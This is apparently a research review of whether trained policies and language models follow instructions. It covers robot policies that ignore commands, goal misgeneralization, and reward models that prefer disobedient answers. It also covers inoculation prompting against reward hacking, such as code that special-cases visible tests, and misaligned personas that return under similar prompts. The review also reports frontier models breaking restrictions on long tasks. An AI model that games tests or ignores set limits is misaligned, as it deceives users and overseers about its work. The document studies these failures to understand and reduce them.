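| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

The Goal result is almost exactly the 10% that the derivation predicts. Commands also made little difference on RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark, where the success rate was 44.6% without them and 47.8% with them.

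On two large collections of real demonstrations, BridgeData V2 and Fractal, the training loss was 0.13 without commands and 0.08 with them. The loss without commands was over 60% higher, although Lian and colleagues call the two comparable. The commands in those collections probably contained information that the pictures didn't.

In *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, Xu and colleagues trained a classifier to guess the command from one frame of a demonstration. They estimated the remaining uncertainty about the command at 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ for the Object suite and 0.07 for their own pick-and-place data, which have 75 different commands. These figures may overstate how well the starting scene predicts the command, because the frames came from anywhere in a demonstration, including moments when the arm was already reaching for its target.

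### Success with an empty or wrong command

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, tested five VLA policies with 450 million to 7 billion parameters. The table shows how success changed when they replaced the correct command with an empty one. A dash means they did not report this comparison for that suite.

| Policy | Object | Spatial | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% to 96% | 92% to 58% | 98% to 12% |
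| GR00T N1.5 | 93% to 70% | – | 97% to 0% |
| X-VLA | 100% to 60% | 98% to 48% | 94% to 10% |
| π0.5 | 91% to 32% | 91% to 55% | 93% to 6% |
| SmolVLA | 89% to 0% | – | – |

Without the command, every policy tested on the Goal suite fell to a success rate of 12% or less. Most policies kept more of their success where the scene reveals the task, but the amount varied widely. On the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT did almost as well without the command, while SmolVLA failed all 500 attempts. A different version of SmolVLA, trained for the MetaWorld benchmark, succeeded on 82% of that benchmark's easy tasks with an empty command and 85% with the correct one. So a policy won't necessarily learn to do without the command, even when the scene reveals the task.

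The results were similar when commands named the wrong object. X-VLA still completed the original task in 60% to 90% of attempts on the Object suite, but in 4% to 10% on the Goal suite. GR00T did so in 50% of attempts on the Object suite and 0% on the Goal suite.

If a policy fails when given an empty command, the failure is hard to interpret, because demonstrations normally come with a command and the unfamiliar input may disrupt the policy. If the policy still succeeds with an empty command, the result is more informative, because it shows that the policy could do the task without a command specifying it.

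### Encoding an instruction without using it

Grant and colleagues also gave π0.5, a policy from the company Physical Intelligence, commands that began with "do not" and then named the task. It did the task anyway in 96.7% of 30 attempts, compared with 86.7% under the ordinary command. They conclude that π0.5 does not follow the meaning of instructions.

π0.5 more likely missed the negation than ignored the whole command. With an empty command, it succeeded in no more than about 60% of attempts on any LIBERO suite, so the words that named the task seem to have helped. A policy has little opportunity to learn what "do not" means from demonstrations, because they show people carrying out commands rather than refraining from something.

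Grant and colleagues tested whether the policies' internal activations contained information about the command. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads these activations, to identify the kind of command a policy had received, such as a correct command, an empty one, a negated one or one naming another object. The probe was right more than 99% of the time for every policy.

A model encodes an instruction if a probe can recover it from the model's activations, but a transformer can carry information about a command's words through many layers without the action expert ever using it. The probe's accuracy also doesn't show that the policies understood the commands, because a classifier can recognize an empty command, or one containing "not", from its wording alone.

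Grant and colleagues tested whether the policies could act on information about the goal by editing the activations at the positions where the command would normally be. In four of the five policies, these edits made the robot pursue the intended goal without any command, while random edits and edits for a different task did not. These four policies could therefore act on information about the goal when it was at those positions.

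The policies could use that information rigidly. In another experiment, the researchers recorded activations from π0.5's action expert during one task and inserted them during another. The arm followed the first task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 attempts, although the policy was receiving images of a different scene. On a real arm, the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its original position before inserting the activations, and the arm went to the original position in all 50 attempts. The policy seems to have learned movements tied to particular places, and a command that only selects among such movements works much like a code.

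### Commands that conflict with the scene

Xie and Alanwar tested more directly whether a robot policy uses the instruction. They kept the starting state fixed, replaced the command with one for another task possible in the same scene, and checked which task the robot completed. Their main experiment covered 21,350 simulated attempts with OpenVLA-OFT.

On the Goal suite, OpenVLA-OFT completed the commanded task in 97% of attempts, whether the command had its original wording or a paraphrase. On the Object suite, it completed the commanded task in at most 1% of attempts. In 97% to 100%, it instead completed the task that usually went with the scene, even when the command named another object in plain view. A single version trained on all the suites completed the commanded task in 98% of attempts on Goal and 0% on Object.

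Damaging the wording of commands in the Goal suite gradually lowered the policy's success rate. The policy completed the commanded task in 74% of attempts when only the content words remained and in 67% when random words were missing. With gibberish or an empty command, it did the same default task every time, such as turning on the stove, so it did the intended task in only 10% to 13% of attempts.

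Xie and Alanwar ran a separate 5,400 attempts with π0.5. On the Goal suite, it also completed the commanded task 97% of the time. On the Object suite, it completed the commanded task in 28% of attempts, the scene's usual task in 30% and neither in 42%. The command clearly affected what π0.5 did there, but often didn't produce the right result. The two policies differ in design and training, but both had trained on LIBERO data, so the amount of information in the commands can't by itself explain why one ignored them and the other didn't.

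In the Goal suite, the policy has practised the swapped command in the same scene. In the Object suite, it has never seen the swapped command with that layout, so it may understand the command but still be unable to reach the object. This could explain many of the attempts in which π0.5 did neither task, but not OpenVLA-OFT's results, because that policy carried on smoothly with the scene's usual task.

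In *LA4VLA*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) changed the picture while keeping the command fixed. They trained a one-billion-parameter policy on short movements in a stated direction, such as lowering an object or moving it left, and tested it on 100 cases.

| Picture given with the command | Share of movements in the commanded direction |
|---|---|
| The picture recorded with that command | 98% |
| No picture | 63% |
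| Another picture from the same scene | 66% |
| A picture from a movement in the opposite direction | 35% |

Random movement would score 50%. The command named the direction in every case, so a policy that relied on it should have done well throughout. The low score without a picture could partly reflect an unfamiliar input. The last row is stronger evidence that the policy did not rely on the command, because when the picture conflicted with the command, the policy moved in the opposite direction more than half the time. These results come from one small policy that Lin and colleagues trained for the test.

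### A shortcut that training didn't take

The suites in these comparisons differ in several ways. To test whether a policy ignores commands because the scene gives information about the task, Xie and Alanwar changed the training data. They trained OpenVLA twice on the Goal suite. In one run, they painted a coloured square in the corner of every training picture, with a different colour for each of the ten tasks. The colour fully identified the task, so reading the command could no longer lower the training loss.

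That was not enough to make the policy trained with squares ignore the command and follow the colour. When the square and the command disagreed, it completed the commanded task in 92% of attempts, compared with 93% for the policy trained without squares. When the command was unreadable, it did the task the square indicated only 7% to 8% of the time. After about 15,000 training steps, it had essentially not learned what the colours meant.

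Xie and Alanwar's explanation is that the pretrained model could already use the command, and that this was enough to fit the training data without learning about the squares. In the Object suite, by contrast, the vision network already represented the layout well. When either of two clues is sufficient, training seems to favour the one the model can use sooner.

This is only one pair of training runs with one artificial clue, and a small square in the corner may be unusually easy to overlook. But the result is still a counterexample to Lian and colleagues' claim that such data prevent a policy from learning to depend on the command.

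### Remedies that change how the policy trains

Lian and colleagues' method, LangForce, adds an objective meant to reward movements that depend on the command. With a for the movement, v for the picture and ℓ for the command, the objective is

log [π(a | v, ℓ) / p(a | v)] = log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v)

The objective is high when the movement is much more probable given the command than given the picture alone. But if the picture already determines the command, which is the situation the objective is meant for, log p(ℓ | v) is zero and, in theory, the objective can't rise above zero whatever the policy does.

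The method still improved results, perhaps for a different reason. The program holds the second term constant when it updates the weights, so in practice it trains the model to predict the command's words from the picture and the internal tokens that feed the action expert. This training might preserve the model's knowledge of language. In one example, the ordinary policy answered a mathematics question with gibberish after robot training, while the LangForce version solved it.

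LangForce raised success from 55.2% to 66.5% on SimplerEnv, a set of simulated tasks, and from 47.8% to 52.6% on RoboCasa. Better control of the arm could account for some of these gains. A test on a real robot is more relevant to instruction understanding, because Lian and colleagues recorded demonstrations for four vegetables in the same scene and the command specified which one to move. Success in that test, measured over 120 attempts, rose from 59.2% to 80.8%.

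The policy in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* has one part that proposes feasible movements from the picture alone and another that uses the command to select or adjust them. Xu and colleagues train the first part, freeze it, and then train the second. When they changed the target in the Object suite's commands to another object in the scene, this policy succeeded 10% of the time. OpenVLA and π0 scored 0%, and π0.5, a later version of π0, scored 1%.

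Its advantage was larger on the researchers' own pick-and-place benchmark, where it scored 84% with familiar objects and 56% with unfamiliar ones, compared with 48% and 38% for π0.5. But *APT*, a later paper from the same group, reports 84% and 70% for π0.5 on a benchmark of the same design. The difference between methods may therefore depend heavily on how well the researchers train the baseline.

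In *APT*, Xu and colleagues also first train the action expert without commands, but they then train all of it with commands instead of freezing what it learned. They compared several policies under two changes from LIBERO-PRO, a modified version of LIBERO. One change moves the objects but keeps the command, and the other names a new target object in the same scene. The first two columns are averages over the four suites, calculated from the paper's results.

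| Policy | Objects moved | New target in the command | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| π0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 21% | 1% | 11% |
| LangForce | 7% | 21% | 14% |
| APT | 20% | 18% | 19% |
| APT, also training the vision-language model | 27% | 28% | 27% |

Xu and colleagues argue that LangForce makes a policy more sensitive to language but worse at adapting to new layouts. The comparison with π0.5 can't establish this, because the two policies also differ in base model and pretraining. A fair test would compare LangForce with the same policy trained without its extra objective.

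The evidence for APT's first stage is better. On the pick-and-place benchmark, adding that stage to the version that also trains the vision-language model raised the success rate from 88% to 98% with familiar objects and from 56% to 84% with unfamiliar ones. This gain is surprising at first because the stage trains on pictures alone, which teaches the same shortcut that can lead policies to ignore commands. Xu and colleagues suggest that an untrained action expert sends disruptive updates into the vision-language model and damages its knowledge of language. If so, a policy may fail to follow commands because training has damaged an ability it started with, as well as because the data rarely require it to use that ability.

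Lin and colleagues first trained a policy without pictures. They divided 9,560 recorded demonstrations into about 33,000 short movements, each with a description, such as an instruction to lift or push. The policy learned to predict these movements from the description and the state of the robot arm, then trained on the target tasks with pictures.

The researchers tested the extra training, which used data without pictures, on a real robot that had to press one of four buttons, put a book in one of three places on a shelf, or put a drink in one of nine squares. The starting scene was the same for every target within a task, so only the command identified the target. Success over 60 attempts was 38.3% without the extra training and 81.7% with it. With the pictures left in, success was only 48.3%, so the additional movement data can't account for most of the gain. Mixing the two kinds of data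 gave 83.3%. On LIBERO, where the policy already averaged 92.9%, training without pictures raised success only to 95.3%.

### Giving one scene several commands

The most direct remedy is to train on data where the robot needs the command to know what to do. Some researchers have done the same for text by writing several instructions for each input. Lian and colleagues recommend collecting more demonstrations in ambiguous scenes, where the robot could do more than one task, and call this the more fundamental long-term solution. Their own method mainly gets more from existing data, which would be expensive to record again.

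*CAST* (2025) adds counterfactual labels to existing recordings, describing what else the robot could have been told to do in the same situation. The researchers compared otherwise identical policies trained with and without these labels. In navigation, the policy trained only on the original labels largely ignored its commands. It could still complete tasks such as "move between the rows of chairs", because avoiding collisions was enough, but it struggled to find a particular object.

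For manipulation tasks, the researchers added distracting objects so that the policy could not infer the task from the image alone. The ordinary policy often wavered between two plausible actions, such as putting an object in the pot or on the cloth. The policy trained with counterfactual labels succeeded twice as often, and only the labels differed in this comparison. This remedy follows from the theory more closely than the others because it directly raises the conditional mutual information.

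### How far the results apply to text models

In the robot experiments, the theory accounts well for when a command is necessary. Without a usable command, several policies succeed on the Goal suite at close to the predicted 10% rate. But the theory doesn't predict what a policy will do when the command is redundant. OpenVLA-OFT didn't use it on the Object suite, π0.5 partly used it, SmolVLA couldn't work without it, and the policy trained with coloured squares relied more on the command than on the picture.

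Learning to use commands also didn't ensure that a policy could follow new ones. In Xie and Alanwar's tests, π0.5 carried out 97% of swapped commands on the Goal suite, all familiar from training, and did almost as well with paraphrases. In the *APT* comparison, it scored 0% on the same suite when the command named a new target object. The two papers may have used different versions of π0.5, but the gap is large enough to take seriously. Training that required the policy to use ten commands taught it to distinguish those ten from each other.

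A robot policy may be much more likely than a pretrained language model to learn the shortcut, for several reasons. The robot datasets are small and repetitive. The Object suite has 500 demonstrations of ten tasks, whereas a text model may train on thousands of kinds of request. A text model's pretraining also includes many requests followed by suitable responses, and its output after fine-tuning is still text. An action expert often starts from random weights and has to learn how words relate to movements from the robot data alone.

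These policies also learned mainly by imitation. Training on rewards would let a policy try different actions in the same scene and learn which ones its command calls for, but this would help only if the scene came with more than one command. Most of the tests were in simulation, and many used LIBERO, so the evidence is less independent than the number of papers suggests. Newer policies may also do better. Physical Intelligence introduced π0.7 in 2026 with claims of new abilities, but Grant and colleagues say it remains unexplored whether those abilities come from combining skills in new ways or from memorizing more movements.

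## Whether a model that understands the instruction aims at what it asks

Training a model on many prompted tasks gives some reason to hope that its goal will be to follow the instruction. A model trained only to label film reviews could have any of several goals that fit its training equally well, such as reporting the critic's opinion, predicting what most readers would say or counting flattering adjectives. If the model is also trained to translate, summarize and write code, with a reward that always depends on the instruction, goals that concern only reviews no longer fit, but the goal of following the instruction fits every task.

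However, the rule "do whatever scores well on this prompt" also covers every task. It requires just as much understanding of the instruction, because what scores well depends on what the prompt asks for. Good instruction following during training therefore can't show whether a model has learned this rule or "do what the instruction asks".

### Two rules that agree until training ends

Suppose a developer uses reinforcement learning to train a model on thousands of kinds of request. One task is to write a function that returns the smallest prime divisor of a number. A program runs the function on five numbers that the model can't see and awards a point if all five results are right. The only reliable way to earn the point is to write a function that works in general, so a model that follows the instruction and a model that does whatever scores well will write the same code. If the scoring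 is equally sound on every other task, the two models earn the same rewards throughout training.

After training, a user asks for a more difficult function and includes five test cases in the prompt. The first model tries to write the general function and says so if it can't. The second may write code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected answers. Nothing scores the model here, so the second rule predicts cheating only if the model behaves as it would if its code were being scored.

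More varied training can rule out particular substitutes. If the developer adds prompts with visible test cases but scores the code on hidden ones, the rule "pass the tests in the prompt" loses points. But no added task can rule out "do whatever scores well", since by definition no rule, including "do what the prompt asks", can earn more. Suppose 2% of the tasks have visible tests and no hidden ones, and that honest attempts at these pass 60% of the time while memorized answers always pass. Doing whatever scores well then earns an average of 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008 points more per task than doing what the prompt asks, a small but consistent advantage.

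Any reason to expect a model to learn the rule developers want must therefore come from how networks learn or what they have already learned. Pretraining text contains many examples of people doing what others ask, and a model can do what a prompt asks without predicting how a scoring program works. Both may give the intended rule an advantage. But the same text describes exams, inspections and ways of cheating on them. A model might also learn separate habits for different kinds of prompt and follow neither rule consistently.

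### Instruction following as a target

This uncertainty matters most for proposals that rely on instruction following to keep very capable AI safe. In 2024 Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, argued that instruction following is an easier target for artificial general intelligence than human values, and that developers are more likely to choose it. He reasoned that developers wouldn't have to specify human values precisely, and that people could tell the system to change course or shut down if something went wrong.

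Critics reply that a model can understand an instruction without having it as its goal, and that giving it the goal seems to be the hard part. Herd agrees that this is hard but thinks developers can do it, at least with some designs. In a later post, *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, he says it looks harder than he previously thought, but that developers are even more likely to try it.

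The critics' point also affects the argument about correction, because an instruction to shut down is a safeguard only if the system aims to carry it out. A system that aims at a high score might comply whenever compliance has scored well, and in ordinary tests it would look the same as one that aims to carry out the instruction.

### Goal misgeneralization

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its developer didn't intend. In the best-known example, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun, rewarding it for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding the obstacles on the way.

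In 2022 Shah and colleagues stressed that this can happen even when the developer has specified the reward correctly. One of their agents had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to do so by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a partner that used the wrong order, the agent followed the partner and kept losing points. It had learned neither the intended goal nor the goal of scoring well. Scoring well, the goal raised in the objection, is therefore only one unintended goal that fits the training data, and training may produce another.

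Varying the tasks is like moving the coin during training. It distinguishes between goals that lead to the same behavior on a single task, but only if those goals call for different behavior on some of the training examples.

### What reward models learn to judge

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, tested whether reward models learn to judge instruction following itself or something that usually accompanies it. A reward model compares two responses to an instruction and picks the better one. Developers can use reward models to score other models in training, so a model scored this way could learn to pursue whatever the reward model mistakenly favours instead of the intended goal.

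The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-30B, a pretrained model with 30 billion parameters, on one kind of instruction and tested it on another. They tried 69 such pairings, some with very different subjects. After training on Python programming problems, the model picked the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Results like this might seem to show that the model had learned to recognize instruction following in general.

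Other pairings separated instruction following from the things that normally go with it. In one test, a prompt gave an instruction and mentioned a reward for disobeying it, such as $100 for answering in capital letters when the instruction forbade them. A reward model trained on general requests and multiple-choice questions often preferred the disobedient response. Reward models also favoured accurate answers when the instruction was to give inaccurate ones.

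A lack of ability probably doesn't explain most of these failures. When Clymer and colleagues trained the model on a few hundred examples of the kind it would face in the test, or on similar examples without misleading cues, its accuracy was close to 100% for most kinds of example. This result isn't conclusive, because the extra training may have taught the model some of the distinctions.

Clymer and colleagues compared the model's choices with a rule that picks whichever response the pretrained model assigns a higher probability. The model's choices matched the rule's on 70% of the test examples, but matched the correct answer on only 66%. One possible reason is that the better response in the training data was usually also the more probable one. But the rule's accuracy on the training data only weakly predicted how often the model and the rule made the same mistakes. The researchers suggest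 that a model may more easily learn features that are common in pretraining text, such as a helpful manner, though they consider the evidence weak.

Larger models, up to 30 billion parameters, did better when only the test subject was different, but on average they did no better on the tests that separated instruction following from what usually accompanies it. Even the best of the other training methods the researchers tried scored near or below chance on 6 of the 15 pairings in their final benchmark.

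The study tested judges built from 2023 models, and a model that writes its own responses may generalize differently. Still, the results show that a model can do well on very different tasks while using the wrong criterion.

### Requesting the flaw during training

When training data reward a flawed behaviour, inoculation prompting changes the instruction instead of correcting the data. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, rewrote the training prompts to request the flaw, then tested the model with ordinary prompts.

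In one example of inoculation prompting, the original prompt asks for a function that finds the smallest prime divisor and includes a test that expects 2 for the number 10. The training solution always returns 2, which passes the test but isn't what the user asked for. The inoculation prompt adds that the code should work only on the provided test case and fail on all other inputs, so the same solution now does what the prompt asks. The training data, which previously fit only the aim of doing whatever scores well, now also fits the aim of doing what the prompt asks. The model could still learn the first aim, but training no longer pushes it to ignore the instruction.

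The researchers trained Qwen-2-7B on data in which every solution cheated in this way. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the trained model wrote more correct solutions than it had before training. Unrelated instructions, such as one not to write code in C#, worked much worse. Inoculation also reduced the unwanted behaviour in three other settings:

- judging restaurant reviews by a misleading clue
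- agreeing with a user's wrong answers in mathematics
- writing harassing replies to online posts

Small changes in wording could have a large effect. In the mathematics setting, telling the model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct worked far better than telling it to "respond as if" it was.

Prompts that drew out more of the unwanted behavior before training tended to work better as inoculation prompts, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four comparisons. In the Qwen-2 experiment, none of the prompts drew out cheating before training, yet inoculation still worked. Wichers and colleagues think this model did not follow the instructions because it had not been instruction-tuned. If so, inoculation can work even when the model does not already do what the inoculation prompt asks.

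*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) gives figures for the same kind of cheating in larger, newer models. The table shows how often each model wrote answers that worked only on the given tests. The inoculated models were trained with a variant of the method that adds clean examples to the data.

| Model | Not asked to cheat, trained without inoculation | Not asked to cheat, trained with inoculation | Asked to cheat, before training | Asked to cheat, trained with inoculation |
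|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 96.3% | 4.9% | 31.5% | 75.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 98.5% | 5.3% | 96.9% | 80.1% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 87.1% | 5.7% | 40.1% | 80.9% |

Inoculation almost eliminated cheating when the prompt didn't ask for it. The high rates in the last column are what we should expect from a model that aims at what the prompt asks, and Gemma also cheated on request before any training. Those rates matter for misuse, because any user can type the request. To learn about the model's goal, we need to know what it does under other instructions.

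### Why inoculation works

The original theory was that inoculation works by making the instruction match the behaviour that training reinforces, so the model doesn't learn to disobey. A member of the project later came to doubt this, and suggests in the discussion below the announcement *Inoculation prompting* that pretrained models have learned a "reward hacking persona", a fairly fixed set of behaviours such as cheating on test cases. On this account, if the inoculation prompt makes the model behave worse than the training data, training creates no pressure to strengthen the persona.

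Doubt about the original theory arose partly from a test that paired prompts requesting cheating with correct solutions. According to the theory, training on these mismatched pairs should have taught the model to ignore instructions, but it did not significantly harm performance on the tasks. Scores on IFEval, the instruction-following benchmark, were unchanged after training on code but fell after training on the online replies, so the evidence against the theory is mixed.

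The discussion also includes a report from the project that specific requests worked better than a general instruction to obtain reward by any means. This weakens the case for the most ambitious use of inoculation, which would protect a model throughout training with one general instruction to exploit the scoring.

Alex Mallen, a co-author of the paper, suggests that the general instruction may work better in reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts. If an otherwise well-behaved model cheats under an inoculation prompt, the prompt is probably why, so rewarding the attempt may strengthen the link between that prompt and cheating. When the training examples come from elsewhere, a vague prompt may not fully explain the behaviour in them.

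The inoculation prompt might also work regardless of its meaning, by becoming a cue for the trained behaviour. A reply to Mallen describes an experiment by Alex Cloud in which a random string worked about as well as a meaningful prompt. The model behaved badly when the string was present because all its training with the string had been on bad behaviour. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, similarly found that a fixed, arbitrary training prompt can keep a model from showing learned traits, wanted or unwanted, when the prompt is absent.

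Unrelated instructions worked poorly in the study by Wichers and colleagues, so a switch can't explain everything. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also compared prompts that request the flaw with placebo prompts. It measured emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. Strong inoculation prompts reduced the rate from about 7% to between 0.2% and 0.3% in three 6.9-billion-parameter models, and prompts that requested the flaw did better than placebos. The prompt's meaning therefore seems to matter in some settings, though it isn't always necessary.

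### When the flaw returns

A second paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) showed that inoculated models still learn the unwanted behaviour. A model trained on insecure code under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" behaved well under ordinary prompts, but the prompt "You are evil" easily brought out its misalignment. The model could have responded this way because it was following the new instruction.

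Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report some results in *Conditional misalignment* that are harder to explain as instruction following. They trained GPT-4.1 on data that can make it adopt Adolf Hitler's persona, using an inoculation prompt about adopting an unexpected character when roleplaying. Without a system prompt, models trained without inoculation claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time, while most of the inoculated models rarely or never did. With the inoculation prompt, the inoculated models' rate was nearly 100%. The persona also appeared at substantial rates when the prompt told the model never to adopt unexpected characters.

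The model seems to have responded to a resemblance between the prompts, since a model aiming at what that prompt asked would have done the opposite. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) supports this explanation. Prompts that brought back more of the suppressed behaviour produced internal activations closer to those of the inoculation prompt, and this similarity predicted their effect better than comparisons of the text alone. But results varied widely between training runs, and with a different inoculation prompt, the persona returned only when the new prompt's wording was very similar to it.

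Another experiment tested whether a model would follow the limits set by its inoculation prompt. The prompt told the model to answer trivia questions with obvious mistakes and to handle everything else truthfully and helpfully. After training on its own wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 received the same prompt with open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly. It gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. These answers violated the second half of the instruction, which had been present throughout training, perhaps because every training example concerned only the first half.

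Training on an ordinary mixture of good and bad data can also teach a model to behave differently depending on the subject. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was on a fishing trip. Both prompts asked for the same kind of help, so a test without fish would have missed the misalignment.

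Inoculation has also had mixed results outside these experiments. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that two models cheated nearly 100% of the time with a training prompt and almost never without it. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* (2026) finds that inoculated models rarely corrected a user's false claim. To correct one, a model must give the right answer as well as stop agreeing with the user.

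Africa and Holmes replaced the English inoculation prompt with a new token that users can't type. When asked to cheat in English, Qwen then cheated 29.7% of the time, about as often as before training. They conclude that their method hides the harmful behaviour instead of deleting it. Developers may still find this useful, and Africa and Holmes report that Anthropic has used inoculation in training some of its Claude models. But if a behaviour is only harder to trigger, its absence from ordinary tests doesn't show what the model aims at.

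### Unwanted actions by current systems

Frontier models train on a far wider range of requests than the models in these experiments, and they still sometimes do things their developers don't want. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks, the company saw new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed, and it paused access. Before restoring limited access, it built new tests from the failures, worked on the model's alignment over long tasks, added monitoring of whole runs, and gave users more visibility and control.

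A model that can work for a long time on an open-ended problem must understand much of what people ask of it. Cases like this therefore show that broad training can produce a model that understands complicated requests without ensuring that it carries them out only in ways people want.

The cases don't show why this happens. A model that aims at a high score might ignore a restriction because breaking it makes success more likely. But a model that aims at what the instruction asks could take the same action if the instruction was unclear about what was off limits. It could also lose track of an early restriction after hours of work, as reasoning models seem to do when they reason at length. Or training might have taught the model to keep trying when something blocks it, and it could do the same when the block is a deliberate limit.

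OpenAI also points out that persistence gives a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking one at each step, independently of the other steps. It would take at least one such action in about 0.2% of runs that last 20 steps, but in 39% of runs that last 5,000. Longer runs alone could therefore cause a sharp rise in incidents, even if what the model aims at stayed the same.

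To separate these causes, researchers would have to vary them one at a time. They could repeat the restriction just before the point where the model broke it, which should help if the model had lost track of the restriction. They could ask the model separately whether the restriction covers the action, to find out whether it had misunderstood. They could also train copies of the model with the same instructions but different scoring, then compare what the copies do when the restriction conflicts with finishing the task. If only the copies whose scoring rewarded violations broke the restriction, that would be strong evidence that the scoring caused the behaviour, but it wouldn't show whether those copies were aiming at a high score or had learned a habit that had earned high scores in training.
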